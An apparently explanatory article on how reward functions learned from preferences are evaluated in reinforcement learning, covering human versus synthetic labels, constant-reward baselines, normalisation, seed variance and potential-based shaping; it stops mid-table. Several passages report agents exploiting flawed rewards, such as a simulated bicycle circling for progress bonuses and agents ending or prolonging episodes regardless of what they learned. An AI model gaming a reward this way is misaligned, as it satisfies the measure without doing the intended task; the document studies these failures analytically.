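### Do simulated teachers predict results with people?

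*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for one method using labels from a program and labels from people. The average score over seven datasets was 78.6 with the program's labels and 75.5 with human labels. The whole decline comes from two datasets with a walking robot, and on one of them the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. On the other five, the two scores were within about four points of each other.

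The ranking of methods might also change when the answers come from people instead of a program that knows the true reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a way to choose the most informative pairs to ask about, which matched or beat four established methods at learning from few labels. Its set-up allows answers from either source. If such a method's advantage held only with the program's answers, a researcher who tested only with those could recommend a more complicated method to people who would gain nothing from it.

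People and programs may also disagree because people interpret the question differently. The simulated teachers in B-Pref all judge a clip by the rewards collected in it, whereas a person might judge the quality of the decisions. For example, a car speeding towards a cliff collects plenty of reward for speed, but most people would prefer a clip in which it brakes. They may contradict the program even if they have exactly the same aim as its designers.

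*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether training changes how people answer. The researchers taught people a rule for judging clips of a delivery game, let them practise with feedback, and then collected labels for 50 pairs. One group learned to compare the rewards collected, and another learned to compare regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. Each group's labels moved towards the rule it had learned. When the fitting assumed that people judge by regret, rewards fitted to the regret group's labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards fitted to a control group's labels. Part of the gap between human and synthetic labels may therefore come from a mismatch between how people answer and the formula used to interpret their answers, which doesn't fit neatly under either mistakes or differing aims.

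### Episode endings that give the task away

Conversely, an agent can score well even though its learned reward is bad. The cart-pole task is an extreme case. Its engineered reward is +1 for every step until the pole falls, so a network that had learned nothing and output 1 in every state would match it perfectly. If episodes end when the pole falls, an agent trained on this constant reward will learn to balance the pole, because it collects more reward the longer the episode lasts. With a constant of −1, the agent will learn to drop the pole as quickly as possible, because ending the episode stops the negative rewards.

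Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the zero point of the learned reward, so they can't distinguish rewards that differ only by a constant at each step. When episodes vary in length, shifting the zero point can make an agent cut its episodes short instead of prolonging them, so the agent's score can depend on a constant that the labels don't determine.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair for detecting a built-in tendency to end episodes. In both tasks, the agent can stay in play until time runs out or move to a final state that ends the episode early. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm with this tendency does well when steps earn −1 and badly when they earn +1, whatever it has learned, so testing on only one of the tasks could make a flawed algorithm look excellent.

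*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes a similar problem in grid worlds where an episode ends early only if the agent reaches the goal. Any reward that is negative everywhere makes the agent hurry to the goal. To expose this, the researchers added worlds where episodes can also end in other ways, so hurrying to the nearest ending isn't enough.

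Christiano and colleagues prevented this leak by replacing early endings with a penalty. Ibarz and colleagues did much the same, but in the submarine game Seaquest their agents never learned to surface, because the penalty for ending the game was small and staying under water left more time to shoot enemies. This kept scores low in all their setups. They report a score of about 500 for their agent and 12,400 for one trained on the true reward. This gap can't all be attributed to the learned reward, because the altered endings also kept the agent's score low. Researchers who change the endings need to train the baseline agent in the changed environment as well.

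### Offline training with the wrong reward

Removing the endings isn't enough when the agent learns offline, only from a fixed set of recordings, because the recordings themselves may show the agent what to do. To test a learned reward offline, researchers attach a reward to every recorded step and then run an offline algorithm.

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) trained agents on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, with the true reward, with zero at every step, or with the dataset's average reward at every step. On one set of recordings of the one-legged Hopper robot, the agent trained with the true reward scored 1,046 and the agent trained with the constant average scored 1,127. On a maze task, agents scored 134.6 with the true reward, compared with 30.5 and 34.5 with the two constants.

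They summarise the need for a reward in a degradation percentage:

$$\frac{\max\big(\text{true} - \text{best without reward},\ 0\big)}{\text{true} - \text{worst without reward}} \times 100\%$$

The runs "without reward" are the two constant-reward agents and a random policy. The random policy scored 44.8 in the maze, so the percentage there is (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5), or about 86%, and it is 0 on the Hopper recordings. Shin and colleagues kept only tasks where the percentage was at least 20% for their main experiments, which left five of the 17 in their table.

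Some of the low percentages may reflect a weak agent. Even with the true reward, the algorithm scored only 572 when trained on expert Hopper recordings, compared with 1,152 on medium-quality ones. An agent that learns so little from expert recordings is a poor test of a learned reward.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on rewards that included zero, random numbers, and the true reward with its sign reversed. Agents trained on these wrong rewards often did better than the behaviour in the recordings, and a few beat agents trained on the true reward.

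Li and colleagues explain this by two things that work together. Offline algorithms are pessimistic, which means that they assume the worst about situations missing from the recordings. In effect, they solve a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi \ V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to staying within the recorded situations}$$

Here $V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the reward $\tilde r$ it receives, whether or not that reward is correct. The recordings are also biased. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so there is no data about what happens afterwards. An agent that avoids situations missing from the data must therefore stay upright, and in many of these datasets the robots that stay up longest also score highest. If every policy that satisfies the constraint is good, the agent will learn a good policy whatever reward it receives.

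The effect weakens when the recordings offer many ways to stay within the data. Recordings that mix behaviour from many stages of training do this, and agents trained on them generally needed the true reward to do well. The effect also weakens for Half-Cheetah, whose recordings all have the same length. On most Half-Cheetah datasets, agents with wrong rewards did no better than imitation, though even that can be close to the best available score. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, a constant reward lowered the agent's score by less than 3% on one Half-Cheetah dataset. How much an agent needs the reward depends on the algorithm as well as the data, so researchers have to run the check with the algorithm they intend to use.

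### What a constant-reward baseline is for

A constant reward contains no information about which behaviour is better, so any score an agent achieves with it must come from the environment, the recordings or the algorithm. Only the improvement over that score can be credited to the learned reward.

Shin and colleagues also tested learned rewards, using five ways of choosing which pairs to label. The scores use a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an agent with the true reward gets 100. On one Half-Cheetah dataset, the five scored between 94 and 100, but the constant reward works out at 95. In the maze, the five scored between 44 and 86, and the constant reward works out below zero. The maze scores are lower, but they are much better evidence that the method learned something. They also show differences between the five ways of choosing pairs, which the Half-Cheetah scores barely do.

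In a small human study by the same researchers, six people labelled clips of the maze task. With the best method of choosing pairs, the agent scored 122.6, against 134.6 with the true reward. No agent without a reward scored above 44.8, so the labels must have taught the agent where to go. The Hopper scores in the 2026 comparison of programmed and human labels are harder to interpret. They were nearly the same with both kinds of label, but they come from a D4RL dataset on which Shin and colleagues found that a constant reward did almost as well as the true one, so good and bad labels might lead to the same score. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a problem with the many earlier studies that relied on D4RL.

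When episodes vary in length, a constant positive reward encourages survival and a constant negative one encourages a quick end, so researchers should try both, along with zero. For offline algorithms, Li and colleagues recommend adding random and reversed rewards. If an agent trained on any of these rewards scores about as well as the one trained on the learned reward, the learned reward may still be good, but its score on that task isn't evidence of this.

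## Final return: how close learned rewards come to the original

Agents trained on learned rewards have nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some tasks and fallen far short on others. In 2017, agents trained on rewards learned from 700 comparisons came close on eight simulated robotics tasks, including Hopper. In 2026, agents trained on rewards fitted to human ratings earned about 40% of the baseline's return on Hopper. The two experiments used different labels, trained their agents differently and defined success differently, so the lower figure doesn't mean the methods got worse.

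### Eight robotics tasks

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on each of eight tasks with 700 human comparisons, with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones, and with the engineered reward. They report that 700 labels nearly matched the engineered reward on every task, though the results are plotted as curves, so this is a judgment from graphs. Average returns were similar, but training on a learned reward was less stable and varied more. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than with the engineered reward, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the learned reward may have been easier to learn from.

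Human labels were typically a little less effective than synthetic ones. Per label, the researchers found them between half as efficient and equally efficient, except on Ant, where they did better. At half the efficiency, 700 human comparisons produce about the same agent as 350 synthetic ones. The loss in return depends on the task, and is close to zero if 350 synthetic labels are already enough to teach it well.

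One of the researchers, rather than an outside contractor, labelled Reacher (in which a robot arm moves its fingertip to a target) and Half-Cheetah because time was short. Progress on Hopper was irregular, which the researchers attribute to a contractor who departed from the labelling schedule.

The rewards for these tasks were also fairly easy to learn. All eight engineered rewards are polynomials of degree at most two in the robot's measurements, and Christiano and colleagues note that a simpler method would have been enough to learn them. They used a neural network so that their method would extend to more complicated goals, but the robotics results are only weak evidence that it does.

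### Seven Atari games

In the Atari games, the reward network had to work from screen images, and the results were more mixed. Ibarz and colleagues later listed the approximate scores below, which are for synthetic labels and cover six of the seven games.

| Game | Score with 3,300 labels | Score with 5,500 labels | Compared with training on the game's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal or close |
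| Pong | 20 | 20 | Equal or close |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | Lower throughout |
| Space Invaders | Not listed | Not listed | Lower throughout |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | Both agents learned poorly |

In Breakout, agents reached a score of 50 with enough labels. In Space Invaders, they never matched the baseline but still learned a good deal, often passing the first level.

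Once an agent plays Pong well, its score is a poor measure of how good the reward is. A game ends when one player reaches 21 points, so an agent that scores 20 has almost no room to improve, and a mediocre reward and an excellent one can both lead to that score.

Seaquest and Q*bert show that final return depends on the training budget. The agents trained on learned rewards for 50 million steps and learned more slowly than the baseline, so a shorter budget would have made the learned rewards look worse. The learning rate was scheduled to reach zero at 80 million steps, so 50 million wasn't a natural end point either.

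In most games, runs with 5,500 human labels did about as well as runs with 5,500 synthetic labels, or slightly worse. They often matched runs with 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40% fewer. The two clear exceptions were Q*bert, where the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, and Enduro, where it beat the baseline because the labellers rewarded any progress towards passing a car. Its Enduro score was still only comparable to what DQN, a stronger algorithm, achieves on the game's own score.

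### Nine games with demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no recordings of expert play, and added three games that are hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Their agents started by imitating the expert and then trained on a reward learned from 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 or 6,800 comparisons. In six of the nine games, 1,133 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone in every set-up.

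They also compared a learned reward with the game's own score, using the same type of agent for both. The learned reward was trained on 6,800 synthetic labels, plus extra pairs in which a program marked the expert's clip as preferred to the agent's.

| Game | Learned reward | Game's own score as reward | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
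| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

Agents trained on the learned reward outscored the baseline in Pong and Private Eye. In the other seven games, they reached between 4% (Seaquest) and 79% (Beamrider) of the baseline's score. The low Seaquest score was partly due to the altered game endings.

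The win in Private Eye depended heavily on the expert. Without the automatically labelled pairs, training on preferences made the agent much worse than imitation alone. The baseline may also be poor. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 65% as much as the baseline, but the baseline scored only 14% of the expert's average.

More labels didn't always help. Without demonstrations, doubling the labels from 3,400 to 6,800 raised the Breakout score from 40 to 100 but lowered Beamrider from 4,000 to 3,000 and Q*bert from 7,800 to 5,800. Each set-up had three runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Breakout scores are especially noisy because they depend on whether the agent discovers that it can send the ball behind the wall.

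Human labels led to higher scores than synthetic labels only in Beamrider. Scores were similar in most games, but human labels led to clearly lower scores in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, for the reasons given earlier.

### Retrained agents and human ratings

Both of these experiments trained the agent and the reward together. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* instead fitted a reward to a fixed set of labels and then trained an agent on it from scratch.

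They fitted each reward in two ways. One used the cross-entropy loss from 2017. The other used Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

$$\text{Soft-TAC loss} = 1 - \text{average of } \; y \tanh\big(\hat G^1 - \hat G^2\big)$$

Here $\hat G^1$ and $\hat G^2$ are the returns of the two examples under the learned reward, and $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If the returns are 3 and 2 and the person preferred the first, the loss is 1 − 0.76 = 0.24.

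The two losses differ most on pairs where the network's prediction strongly contradicts the label. Suppose the network predicts returns of 13 and 3, but the second example is labelled as better. The cross-entropy loss is about 10 and keeps growing as the gap widens, so one mislabelled pair can strongly affect the whole fit. The Soft-TAC loss is almost 2, its maximum, and barely changes with the prediction, so the pair has little effect on training. This helps when the label is wrong, but it also means the network learns little from a label that correctly identifies a large error.

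The labels for Hopper and Reacher came from the rating study by Kharyal and colleagues, in which six people rated Hopper videos and seven rated Reacher videos. The researchers trained separate rewards for each person and averaged the results.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Engineered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Reacher, final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
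| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |

The learned rewards fell well short on all three tasks. The raters couldn't see torque, but this explains almost none of the gap on Hopper. With three motors and torques between −1 and 1, the torque penalty can subtract at most 3 points over a 1,000-step episode. On Reacher, where returns are much smaller, the penalty may explain more of the gap.

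The Hopper result may be even weaker than it looks. The standard version of the task gives one point per step for staying upright, for up to 1,000 steps. An agent that stands still until time runs out earns about 1,000 points, close to the average under both losses. An agent that hops forward quickly and then falls can also earn 1,000, so the two can't be told apart by return alone without a video or a separate measure of distance travelled.

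In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of videos. The learned reward was a weighted sum of the same eight features as the engineered one, such as distance from the pad, tilt and engine use, so only the weights had to be learned. Agents trained on the learned rewards still landed on the pad less often than those trained on the engineered reward, although the learned rewards agreed better with the researcher's comparisons than the engineered reward did.

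The engineered reward is a hard standard to match here. In the same work, practitioners tuned the eight weights by hand. Five of them worked without the coefficient as a guide, and four of those five produced rewards whose agents never landed on the pad. The fifth produced a reward whose agents landed there 99% of the time. The rewards learned with Soft-TAC did significantly better than this group's. A learned reward can therefore fall short of a benchmark's polished reward and still beat what most practitioners write in one sitting.

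### A racing game in which a learned reward won

The researchers also tested the two losses in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator. Agents trained on the Soft-TAC reward averaged 270.7 seconds for their fastest lap, compared with 276.0 for the game's default training reward and 277.7 for the cross-entropy reward. The Soft-TAC agents failed to finish a lap with about one of the 552 cars, compared with five for the default reward and eleven for cross-entropy.

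This result provides little evidence about learning from people, because the labels came from a program that compared recorded laps and chose the faster one. Only the weight on progress along the track was learned, and the rest of the default reward stayed fixed. The default weight was 1, cross-entropy lowered it to about 0.5, and Soft-TAC raised it to about 7. A designer who cared only about lap times could have tried a weight of 7 by hand.

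The experiment does show that labels can leave a weight poorly determined. The two learned rewards ordered the recorded laps almost equally well, yet their agents' lap times differed by seven seconds. The cross-entropy weight stopped growing when the pairs that contradicted it offset the pairs that supported it. Soft-TAC ignored the contradicting pairs and kept raising the weight.

Also, the default reward balances progress against other aims, while lap time measures only speed. Beating it on lap time is therefore different from matching an engineered reward on that reward's own return, as the agents of 2017 did.

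In a second racing experiment, experts watched races and ranked them from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairs for learning the weights on overtaking and collisions. Agents trained on the aggressive Soft-TAC reward averaged 24.1 collisions, compared with 9.3 for the default reward. Agents trained on the timid reward averaged 1.0, compared with 4.4. The default reward penalises collisions, so scoring the aggressive agents by it would have penalised them for the behaviour they were trained to produce.

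### Why the results can't be lined up

| Experiment | Labels | Input to the learned reward | Agent | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics tasks, 2017 | 700 comparisons by people | Observations and actions | Co-trained | Return without the torque penalty |
| Nine Atari games, 2018 | Up to 6,800 comparisons, mostly synthetic, plus demonstrations | Screen images | Co-trained | Game score |
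| Hopper and Reacher, 2026 | 113 to 159 ratings per person | Observations and actions | Retrained | Return |
| Lunar Lander, 2026 | 148 comparisons by one researcher | The engineered reward's eight features | Retrained | Landings on the pad |
| Gran Turismo lap times, 2026 | 1,429 synthetic comparisons | One feature | Retrained | Lap time |

Label counts are hard to compare, even between experiments with people. For Hopper and Reacher, the researchers turned ratings into comparisons by pairing up the videos and dropping ties. One person's 159 ratings of Reacher videos gave 159 × 158 / 2 = 12,561 pairs, or 9,195 after ties were dropped. That is 13 times the 700 comparisons of 2017, but it comes from only 159 separate judgements. An error in rating one video affects every pair that includes it, up to 158 pairs.

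The two studies also differ in which videos people judged. In the 2017 study, people kept judging new behaviour as the agent improved, so the labels covered what it was currently doing. In the 2026 study, raters judged a fixed set of videos, so an agent trained later on the finished reward can reach situations that none of the videos showed.

Synthetic experiments can avoid this difficulty by choosing convenient clips. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) trained agents on learned rewards in eleven robotics tasks. They first trained an agent on the engineered reward, saved 500 recordings of its behaviour as it progressed from clumsy to skilled, and drew 100,000 synthetic comparisons from them. Producing these recordings requires an engineered reward, so the method can't be used for tasks that lack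 one.

### Turning returns into percentages

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues divide an agent's return by the baseline's. The same division gives 1,011 / 2,540, or 0.40, for Soft-TAC in Hopper. In Reacher, every return is negative, so a higher ratio means a worse result. Soft-TAC gets −23.3 / −3.5, or about 6.7, and the cross-entropy agents get 8.7.

Inverting the ratio doesn't help, because the zero point of the engineered reward is arbitrary. Every Reacher episode lasts 50 steps, so if the designers had added one point per step, the agents would behave exactly as before, but the returns would be 26.7 and 46.5 and the ratio would be 0.57.

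Subtracting a floor from both returns, as in the earlier example with a random policy, solves this problem:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{learned} - \text{floor}}{\text{engineered} - \text{floor}}$$

A constant added to all three returns cancels out. If a random policy earned −45 in Reacher, the Soft-TAC agents would score (−23.3 + 45) / (−3.5 + 45), or 0.52, and the cross-entropy agents would score 0.35, so the better agents would again have the higher score.

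The choice of floor can change the conclusion. A Hopper robot that stands still earns about 1,000 points. Using that as the floor instead of zero lowers the Soft-TAC agents' normalised return from 0.40 to (1,011 − 1,000) / (2,540 − 1,000), or about 0.01. Both numbers are correct, but the second measures progress beyond standing still, which is closer to what most people would mean by learning to hop.

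The top of the scale varies too. When Ibarz and colleagues combined their nine games in one chart, they set a random policy's return to 0 and the best return from any of their set-ups to 1. Their agents scored poorly in Seaquest in every set-up, yet the best of those scores counts as 1, as does a near-perfect score in Pong. The chart is useful for comparing set-ups but doesn't show how close any of them came to the engineered reward.

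How large an improvement looks depends on the baseline. In Gran Turismo, the Soft-TAC agents were about 2% faster than the agents trained on the default reward. Compared with the game's built-in drivers, the Soft-TAC agents were 2.9% faster and the default-reward agents were 0.9% faster, so the Soft-TAC agents' lead was about three times as large. Reporting the raw lap times lets readers make both comparisons.

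### How much a few runs can show

Two agents trained on the same reward can end up with very different returns because their random starting points and exploration differ. A number called the seed fixes this randomness, and researchers train several agents with different seeds to see how much the results vary.

In the 2026 Hopper experiments, ten runs with one annotator's cross-entropy reward averaged 973, with a standard error of 143. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so the standard deviation across runs was about 143 × √10, or 450.

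If single runs have standard deviation $s$, the difference between one human-label run and the average of five synthetic ones, as in the 2017 robotics results, has standard deviation

$$s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 1.1\,s.$$

With $s$ = 450, that is about 490 points. Human labels could therefore appear 400 points better or worse than synthetic ones even if the two were equally good. The algorithm used in 2017 may have varied less, but we can't estimate that from a single run. Comparing ten runs with ten others would reduce the figure to about 200 points.

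By this standard, the shortfall on Hopper in 2026 is statistically reliable, because the gap of about 1,500 points between the learned and engineered rewards is roughly seven times its standard error. The 20-point gap between the two losses could easily be due to chance.

Averages can also hide large differences between runs. For the cross-entropy reward in Lunar Lander, ten runs had an average success rate of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.167. This is the largest standard error possible for ten numbers between 0 and 1 that average 0.5, and it arises only if five agents landed on the pad every time and five never did. Someone who trained a single agent this way would therefore have got one that always landed on the pad or one that never did, not one that landed there half the time.

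When several people supply labels, the results also depend on which people are sampled. On Reacher, Soft-TAC beat cross-entropy by 7.3 points on average, but most of this came from one of the seven annotators, whose agents scored −21.0 with Soft-TAC and −53.2 with cross-entropy. Without that annotator, the lead is 3.2 points. Results also varied widely between people under the same loss, from −13.3 to −48.4 with Soft-TAC. Showing how the method works for other people would require more annotators, since more runs per person would only make the average for these seven more precise.

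Choosing the best seed exaggerates performance. The best of three runs is expected to score about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, which would be some 380 points in the Hopper example. Ibarz and colleagues averaged over runs when they reported scores, but their plots of learned reward against game score used the most successful of three runs with synthetic labels. They had only one run with human labels, so selection may explain part of the apparent advantage of synthetic labels in those plots.

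Colaço Carr and colleagues were more careful. They trained ten agents per method and task and counted a difference as significant only if the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. This takes a lot of computing time, and in some environments even one run takes too much. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) studied rewards for pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway traffic. They decided against judging the rewards by training agents on them, partly because training any agent in these simulators takes so much computing time.

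### Tuning and the choice of checkpoint

Good settings for a reinforcement learning algorithm depend on the reward. Christiano and colleagues took most of their settings from earlier work that trained on engineered rewards, and adjusted only the exploration bonus on the robotics tasks. This probably favoured the baseline, which was also trained on engineered rewards.

The opposite bias arises when researchers tune the learned-reward agent by looking at its engineered return. The hidden reward then helps the agent, even though the agent never receives it. Ibarz and colleagues chose the scale of their learned reward by experiment because training was very sensitive to it. They used the same scale for all nine games, which limits how much any one game's score could have influenced the choice. For Hopper and Reacher, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* searched six combinations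 of settings for each annotator and each loss. Such a search is fair if it picks the combination that best predicts held-out labels, because a user with a new task could do the same. Picking the combination with the highest engineered return would overstate the results such a user could expect.

The final return also depends on which version of the agent counts as final. Researchers save copies, called checkpoints, during training. Suppose the last five checkpoints of two agents have these returns:

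| Agent | Last five checkpoints | Average | Last | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 600, 1,400, 900, 1,300, 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,400 |
| Engineered reward | 1,150, 1,200, 1,180, 1,220, 1,200 | 1,190 | 1,200 | 1,220 |

Training on the engineered reward gives a higher return on average and at the last checkpoint, but the learned reward gives a higher return at the best checkpoint. Since training on learned rewards tends to be less stable, reporting the best checkpoint usually overstates how well they perform.

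For Hopper and Reacher, the researchers averaged returns over the last ten checkpoints, with ten episodes per checkpoint. This smooths out fluctuations late in training but doesn't replace extra runs, because checkpoints from the same run share the same history. Ten runs evaluated this way give 1,000 episodes but only ten independent agents.

In Gran Turismo, the researchers instead picked checkpoints by the quality they wanted, such as the fastest lap, and applied the same rule to every reward. This selection can strongly affect the results. The default reward had the same weights in both driving-style experiments, but its agents averaged 9.3 collisions when the researchers selected for aggressive driving and 4.4 when they selected for timid driving.

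Scoring the whole training curve avoids the need to choose a checkpoint, but it does not measure final return. Colaço Carr and colleagues scored agents by the area under the curve of return against training steps. Suppose one agent climbs steadily to a return of 1,000 in the first fifth of training and stays there, while another climbs steadily to 1,500 over the whole run. Their average returns during training are 900 and 750, so the first agent has the larger area even though the second finishes 500 points higher.

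## Learning speed: why a learned reward can train an agent faster

Agents trained on learned rewards have sometimes earned a higher return under the engineered reward than baseline agents trained on that reward directly. Chance may explain some of these results. In the other cases, the baseline agent can't have learned the best policy by the end of training, because no policy earns a higher return than the best one. Something about the other agent's training must have brought it closer to that policy in the same time.

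### Two measures of speed

Researchers can measure learning speed by counting the steps an agent needs to reach a chosen return, or by taking the area under the training curve, as Colaço Carr and colleagues did. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) record the steps to 50% and 80% success for agents learning to cross small mazes, as well as the area under the success curve on a scale from 0 to 1.

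These measures can rank agents differently from one another and from the final return. Suppose agent A's return climbs steadily from 0 to 900 over the first million steps and then levels off. Agent B's return climbs to 600 over the same million steps, then more slowly to 1,000 at 5 million.

| | Return at 1 million steps | Return at 5 million steps | Average over 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
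| Agent A | 900 | 900 | 810 |
| Agent B | 600 | 1,000 | 700 |

A claim that one reward "trains faster" needs to specify a training budget or a score threshold. At 1 million steps, A's reward is better by 300 points, but at 5 million, B's is better by 100. The ranking changes at 4 million steps, when B passes 900 points. A is the first to reach 500 points, but only B ever reaches 950. Measured by area under the learning curve, A is ahead at 5 million steps, and if both agents' scores then stay constant, A keeps that lead until about 10.5 million.

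The average number of steps to 80% success can be misleading when some runs never reach that threshold. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's conditions, three of ten runs never learned the task, so averaging over the other seven would make that condition look faster than it was.

### Steps, labels and hours

Training with a learned reward requires people's time for labeling as well as steps in the environment. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 for computing and about $36 for labels, assuming five hours of labeling at the US minimum wage. These costs were close enough that saving steps and saving labels were about equally worthwhile. Steps would cost far more on a physical robot, which wears out and needs supervision.

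The number of labels isn't a reliable guide to how many hours people spend labeling. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while just to understand what was happening in a short clip, but that judging time for longer clips grew roughly in proportion to length. The reward network learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. The researchers used the shortest clips for which judging time was proportional to length. A method that halves the number of labels by making each clip four times as long could easily take people more time.

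Ibarz and colleagues plotted their Atari scores against hours of human time. At their rate of 750 labels an hour, the full 6,800 labels take about nine hours. Expert demonstrations take much less time, with the recordings for Montezuma's Revenge lasting about 20 minutes in total. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

An agent can therefore learn in few environment steps but still take many hours to train once labeling time is included. The baseline agent needs no labels, although somebody had to write and debug its reward.

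### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

An obvious way to speed up learning is to reward the agent for progress. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching its goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forwards now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the bicycle can gain a point per round trip by going back and forth forever. With no discounting, that earns more than reaching the goal. Similarly, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle in a 1998 experiment for driving towards its goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, it drove in circles around its starting point.

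Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential shaping. In the bicycle example, $\gamma = 1$ and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forwards still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

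The best policies survive because the bonuses cancel. Over an episode of three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

In an episode of any length, each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. States that end the episode must have a potential of 0, so the total for a finished episode is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever route the agent took. From a given starting state, shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the ranking of policies, including which is best, stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added bonus preserves the best policy in every environment.

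### A corridor with three cells

A good potential can make a task much easier, as in a corridor of three cells in a row followed by a goal that ends the episode. Entering the goal earns 1 point, everything else earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of a cell is the best return available from it, which the agent earns by walking straight to the goal. The value is 1 for the third cell, 0.9 for the second and 0.81 for the first. These values can serve as potentials, with 0 for the goal.

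| Move | Engineered reward | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cell to second | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 |
| Second cell to third | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Third cell to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Standing still in the first cell | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 | −0.081 |
| Second cell back to first | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 | −0.171 |

Under the engineered reward, a new agent in the first cell gets 0 whatever it does, and learns nothing until it reaches the goal by chance. Under the shaped reward, every correct step earns 0 and every mistake brings an immediate penalty, so the agent can choose well by looking one step ahead. The task itself hasn't changed. Standing still once in the first cell lowers the engineered return from 0.81 to 0.729, and the penalty in the table equals that loss of 0.081.

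*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) defines the reward horizon as the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. In the corridor, shaping cuts the horizon from three decisions to one. The savings grow quickly in larger tasks. With four actions and no randomness, an agent has 4 plans to try when the horizon is one and more than a million when it is ten. The learning algorithm that Laud and DeJong analyse needs exponentially more experience as the horizon grows.

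Potential shaping can also be seen as giving the agent a head start. Wiewiora (2003) proved that it produces the same updates as leaving shaping out and adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates of future reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this proof doesn't automatically apply to neural networks.

But only someone who already knows the way through the corridor can write down the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar describe an experiment by Adamczyk and colleagues that used the agent's running estimates of value as the potential. This helped in some environments and hurt in others.

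### Same best policy, different results

Potential-based reward shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy and the ranking of the others. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the speed of learning still depends on the choice of potential.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested two potentials in a nine-by-nine maze where a line of lava with one gap separates the start from the goal. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of cells, and stepping into the lava ends the episode. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path through the gap. Apart from a small effect of the time limit, neither changes which policy is best. Each row of the table averages ten runs of 3 million steps.

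| Reward | Area under the success curve | Final success | Episodes ending in lava, first 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
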